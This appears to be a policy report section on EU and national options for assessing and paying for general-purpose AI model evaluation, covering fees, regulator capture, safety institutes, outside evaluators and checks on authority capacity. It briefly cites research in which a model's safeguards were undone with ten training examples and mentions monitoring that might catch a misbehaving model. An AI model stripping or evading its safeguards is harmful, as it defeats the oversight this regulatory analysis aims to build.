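Sorting changes is harder for models, because the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid a model's safeguards with only ten training examples. A regulator would do better to sort updates by their test results. The provider could run an agreed set of tests on each new version and release it at once if the scores stayed within set margins. Only a version outside the margins would need a full review. This would work only if the regulator kept some of the tests secret and replaced them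 often.

Approval before sale could also come too late to prevent harm during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Medicines law addresses this by requiring a company to get permission before it first gives an experimental drug to people. The AI equivalent would be a check before a company gives a new model internet access or lets it work unsupervised inside the company. This fits Stein and Dunlop's proposal for checks during development.

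The last objection is that a regulator paid by an industry may come to serve it. The best-known evidence is a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines attached to the fees, not from the money itself, and a government could charge fees without agreeing to such deadlines.

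Medicines agencies also try to protect individual judgement. EMA pays its assessors' agencies whether or not the medicine is approved. Since May 2025, experts who have worked for a drug company have generally faced three years of restrictions on what they can assess. EMA tightened these rules after court rulings, including one on Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal of Hopveus in 2024, partly because an expert EMA had consulted had interests in rival products.

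These protections would be harder to copy for AI. EMA collects fees from hundreds of companies, so it can risk displeasing any one of them, but a regulator of the most advanced models would depend on fees from perhaps a dozen. A three-year restriction would also exclude many of the people who know how to test such models, since most of them have recently worked for a developer or been paid by one.

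## Ways to organise and pay for model assessment

A government that wants general-purpose AI models assessed has roughly four choices. It can train and fund its existing product-safety authorities, put the work in one central office, have a safety institute do the regulator's testing, or make providers pay for outside evaluators and have a regulator check those evaluators. The EU already does a little of each.

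| Arrangement | Staff | Access | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing authorities | A few evaluators per country, and inspectors who can recognise an AI case | The product, its maker's instructions and filters, and ordinary paid access to the model | Free software and shared question banks in each language |
| Central office | Specialists in every risk area, plus lawyers | Legal power to demand weights, logs and documents | Private tests, isolated computers and contractors |
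| Safety institute as laboratory | The institute's evaluators, and a few people at the regulator who can commission tests and question the results | The regulator's legal powers, extended to the institute | What the institute already has, with records good enough for court |
| Evaluators paid by providers | Evaluators outside government, and a public team to check them | Access like an employee's, on terms the provider can't change alone | The evaluators' own tests, and secret ones for spot checks |

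### Training the inspectors already in place

Supporters of existing authorities point out that people usually use a model as part of a product, and that national inspectors know the products and the companies that sell them. According to Ashton, even Orgalim and BusinessEurope, two industry associations that want a new EU-level authority, accept that national bodies understand their local markets better.

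The Commission considered this approach in its review of Regulation 2019/1020, the main EU law on market surveillance. The Product Compliance Institute's *Revision of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* lists the problems under review, including too few staff and too little specialist knowledge of new technology. One possible remedy was better guidance and training, with no change to the law.

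Most inspectors would only need to learn to recognise that a toy's fault might lie in its model, and to preserve the evidence. They would record the conversations, note the date and software version, and immediately ask the toy company for its instructions and filters. A short course could probably teach this. Three specialists in each EU country could test the models. At the German regulator's staff costs, all 81 specialists would cost about €9 million a year, though probably less because salaries are lower in much of the EU.

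Consumer groups could help find cases, as they did with the Cayla doll and the Kumma bear. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants more funding for such groups' projects and a formal channel through which they can alert national authorities and the Commission to dangerous products. It accepts that consumer groups can't replace the authorities.

The main danger in this arrangement is that the specialists would get too little practice. A small country might have one serious case a year about a talking toy, and its three evaluators would spend the rest of their time answering complaints. They would fall behind on developments in the field, and the best would leave.

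Authorities already pool their cases. Thirteen of them sent magnetic toys to a single laboratory in 2022, and a talking bear sold in Finland is usually sold in Spain too. One country's specialists could design and run a test for everybody, while other countries checked the answers in their own languages. This would work well for toys but do little for systemic risks, because even 81 evaluators with ordinary customer accounts can't examine a hosted model without its safeguards.

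Quotas could also discourage authorities from testing AI products. Orgalim wants the EU to set minimum criteria for checks so that authorities carry out more of them. If every check counted the same, an authority could meet its target by looking at hundreds of online listings and never test an AI toy, because testing takes far longer.

### One central office for models

A few dozen companies make nearly all the leading models and sell the same ones in every member state, so it makes little sense for 27 countries to examine them separately. Christoph also points to data protection, where national authorities enforce EU law against large technology companies, and critics have accused some of them of lacking resources and applying the law inconsistently. The AI Act avoids these problems by letting the Commission fine model providers directly.

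The Commission's AI Office would need many more people to supervise general-purpose models properly. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. In July 2026, the Office's safety unit and its regulation and compliance unit had 72 staff between them. If those are the right units to compare, they would have to add about 22 people a year for four years. The Office recently took most of a year to add about 20 people across all its teams.

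At German staff costs, 160 people would cost about €18 million a year. If a third of them were evaluators, they could carry out about 73 full evaluations a year on the earlier assumptions, including 32 person-weeks per evaluation. That would be enough to test 20 models three times each and leave some time to design new tests.

Providers could pay for model assessment through fees, as drug companies do at the European Medicines Agency. The EU has a closer precedent in the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission charge very large online platforms an annual fee for supervising them. The AI Act has no comparable fee for model providers, so legislators would have to add one. They could avoid two problems with the platform fee. It can't exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes no profit pays nothing. The same rule would exempt any AI developer that was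 losing money. In 2025, the EU's General Court also annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

A central office's main weakness is that nobody can step in if it is slow or unwilling to act. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading providers are based, and it could delay a case to avoid a dispute. A more likely problem is that an inspector's question about a single toy waits for months while the Office deals with OpenAI.

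Supporters can reply that national authorities keep their powers over products, so if the AI Office does nothing about a model, the toy authority can still recall a toy bear that uses it. The 30-day deadline in Article 75(3) now covers only requests about high-risk systems. Legislators could also extend it to requests about any product in which an authority suspects that the model is at fault. The Office would then need a few staff working mainly on these requests.

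### A European authority for products

The EU may also centralise some of its product enforcement. The Commission raised the idea of an EU market surveillance authority in its 2025 single market strategy, and France called for one that December. BEUC asks for stronger EU-level enforcement and more effective national surveillance in *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026). Orgalim and BusinessEurope support a new authority if it doesn't duplicate the work of national ones.

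The European Product Act could create such an authority. It would combine the rules on market surveillance with the general framework for product law (Council of the EU, 2026). The press obtained a draft in September 2026, and *Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026) describes plans for stronger enforcement at EU level, more liability for online marketplaces and a market surveillance fee on imports. The fee would depend on the estimated cost of checking the goods and would be lower for bulk shipments than for parcels sent straight to consumers.

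*EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) also reported that the Commission planned to release the proposal on 6 October. That month the Commission proposed changes to standard-setting, planned as a companion law, but it is unclear whether it has formally proposed the Product Act itself. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the Act, so it would hardly help with any case open now.

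Press accounts of the draft mention nothing specific to software or AI. Even a one-cent fee on each of the 5.8 billion low-value parcels that entered the EU in 2025 would raise €58 million, nearly four times what the EU now spends annually on market surveillance. But customs officers can charge the fee only on a talking toy bear, not on the AI model behind it, which answers over the internet from a server abroad. Toy importers would therefore pay for any tests of the model, and its provider would pay nothing.

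The draft would also require marketplaces to check that a product has a digital product passport (an electronic record of its identity and compliance) or a similar record naming its manufacturer. This requirement could be more useful for AI. If legislators required a talking toy's passport to name the toy's AI model and version, an inspector would know from the start which provider to ask about.

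On 5 October 2026, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, called for an "EU Product Compliance Agency". It argued that Europe has largely harmonised its product rules but that countries still apply and enforce them very differently. Besides market surveillance, the agency would cover accreditation, notification (the approval of outside assessors) and digital product data, according to Retail-News' *TÜV fordert EU-Agentur für Produktsicherheit und Compliance* (2026).

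The association's members are paid to test and certify products, so they would probably gain from stricter, more uniform rules that kept out cheaper, less careful rivals. However, an agency responsible for accreditation and notification would also have some authority over the members, so the proposal is not purely self-serving.

A product agency could help with AI cases even without evaluators of its own. It could collect evidence about the same toy from several countries and send the AI Office one well-prepared request instead of a dozen. The EU would still need model evaluators, and the agency and the AI Office could still disagree about whether a fault lay in the toy or the model.

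The Commission is seeking similar powers in consumer law. On 11 November, it proposed giving itself the power to investigate large breaches directly and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). At present it can only coordinate national authorities in such cases.

### A safety institute as the regulator's laboratory

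The UK AI Security Institute has resources that most regulators lack, including experienced evaluators and a simulated company network that took five months to build. Supporters of giving a safety institute a formal role argue that duplicating these resources inside a regulator would be wasteful. Official medicines laboratories work in a similar way, testing samples and leaving the decision to the medicines agency.

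In Britain, the Office for Product Safety and Standards could send the institute a talking toy and a list of questions, then decide for itself whether to recall the toy. The office would need a few people who understood model testing well enough to ask the right questions and notice a weak answer. The institute would have to keep records that a court would accept and let its staff appear as witnesses. It would also need a legal power to demand access on the regulator's behalf if it had to test a hosted model without its safeguards.

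Other countries have bodies that could take on this work. France's national testing laboratory, LNE, tests both toys and AI. In September 2026, the TÜV-Verband called on politicians to provide resources for the AI Office and for an AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin.

The main objection, which the institutes themselves raise, is that developers might cooperate less if the findings could lead to a fine.

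A government could address this by separating the two kinds of work in law. In American air accident investigations, nobody may use the investigators' official report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so airlines and manufacturers have less to fear from helping. Similarly, an institute could promise not to pass on anything a developer shared voluntarily before release, and use the regulator's legal powers for a separate test of the released model.

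The separation would be imperfect. An evaluator who had seen a weakness in a model during voluntary tests would know where to look in the formal test, and the company would probably object. The institute could use different staff for each kind of test, but it might not have enough biologists for two teams.

### Evaluators paid by the provider

Companies already pay for most of the testing of medicines and phones. Making AI providers pay for outside evaluators would let the regulator draw on people it can't hire at civil service salaries. On 21 September 2026, the TÜV-Verband called for compulsory tests of the most capable models before they go on the market, carried out by authorities or by independent testing organisations with a public mandate. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, cited recent security incidents. The association has a commercial interest, because compulsory testing would create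 a new market for its members.

The evaluators could visit the company for each new model or work there permanently, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic. Permanent teams would see more, including models that the company uses only internally, but placing six evaluators at each of ten providers would take 60 people, more than the AI Office's entire safety unit.

An evaluator who wants a company's business next year has a reason to be lenient or not to look very hard. In one of the best-known failures of outside assessment, TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with silicone not approved for medical use. Poly Implant Prothèse hid the silicone before TÜV Rheinland's announced visits, and French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland said it had also been deceived,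 but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

EU law on medical devices now requires outside assessors to make unannounced visits. An AI evaluator could do something similar with an undercover account.

There is also good evidence that changing how auditors get paid makes them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half got an auditor chosen at random, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that somebody might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

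Regulators could copy much of this for AI. Providers would pay into a fund, the AI Office would choose the evaluator, and its own staff would repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model. The method would work less well for broad judgements, such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, because there is no measurement to repeat. Choosing evaluators at random would also make little difference, because the field has so few independent ones.

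The Commission would need a clear legal basis to impose such evaluators. In 2004 it ordered Microsoft to pay for a monitoring trustee, an outside expert with access to the company's staff, premises and source code. An EU court struck down that part of the decision in 2007, ruling that the Commission could not delegate its investigative powers to such a trustee or make Microsoft pay for one.

Article 93 of the AI Act may provide a way around this problem. Christoph notes that it lets the Commission make legally binding any commitments a provider offers to deal with a systemic risk. A company facing a long investigation might offer to host and pay for Commission-approved evaluators, as merging companies often do with trustees. Anthropic and OpenAI could then no longer end the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

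### Five questions to ask about an authority

A government will probably announce new powers and budgets long before anybody tests a model, whichever arrangement it chooses. Readers can use these questions to check whether an authority is able to assess models yet.

| Need | Question | Evidence | Sign of false capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Which rule would it use to open a case about this model or product today? | A designation in force and a duty that already applies to the company | A designated body whose powers start in two years |
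| Staff | How many people in post have run a model evaluation themselves? | Job descriptions and a list of past evaluations | A designated body with no evaluator in post, or a headcount made up mostly of lawyers and coordinators |
| Access | When did it last get more access than a customer has, and how long did that take? | The dates, the version of the model and the level of access | A power that nobody has used, or access that the provider can withdraw |
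| Tools | Could it start testing an unfamiliar model this month? | Logs of a finished test, unpublished questions and human checks of the grading | A contract with nothing delivered, or a public test that every leading model passes |
| Defensible finding | Has another laboratory repeated one of its results, or has a decision survived a challenge? | A written decision that states the limit and the reasons for it | A report that never explains what result would have led to action |

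The question about staff comes first because the other answers are hard to judge without it. An authority needs a good evaluator to tell whether a contractor's report is sound. Once it has one, it can borrow software and ask another body for access.

The **Bundesnetzagentur**, Germany's network regulator, does reasonably well on jurisdiction. It has been a market surveillance authority for AI since 29 July 2026, although the AI Office supervises the models and the main high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. Some details were still unsettled that summer. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband welcomed an understanding between the federal and state governments to pool AI market surveillance at the regulator, but said the governments still had to conclude an administrative agreement.

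In January 2026, about 34 full-time-equivalent staff supervised companies under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act together, and no published figure shows how many of them have ever evaluated a model. In July, the TÜV-Verband was still calling for the regulator to get the people and equipment it needed.

The regulator has no better access to hosted models than a paying customer, except for what it can demand from the product's manufacturer. Its laboratories measure radio signals. It has a good record of acting on technical evidence, as with the Cayla doll, but has not yet published a finding about a general-purpose model. For now, it could probably handle a case about a talking toy with outside help, but it could not assess the model the toy uses on its own.

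**The AI Office.** The Office has clearer jurisdiction over models than any other authority in Europe, though there are gaps for unreleased models and, until August 2027, for older ones such as GPT-4o. It probably passes the staff test too. Its safety unit had 36 people in late July 2026 by Stan's count and 38 by a Commission official's, most of them with technical backgrounds. That may still be too few people to test several new models at once.

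The Office has strong access powers but has barely used them. It has sent information requests to more than 30 companies but has not announced any demand to examine a model under Article 92. Its tools are hard to judge from outside, and its contractors are still doing much of the work on them.

The Office has never published a finding against a provider, so it has not yet had to defend one. If the Commission opens formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, outsiders should check whether it tests the models itself or relies on the companies' documents. A case built on documents could still end in a justified fine, but it would leave the questions about access and tools unanswered.
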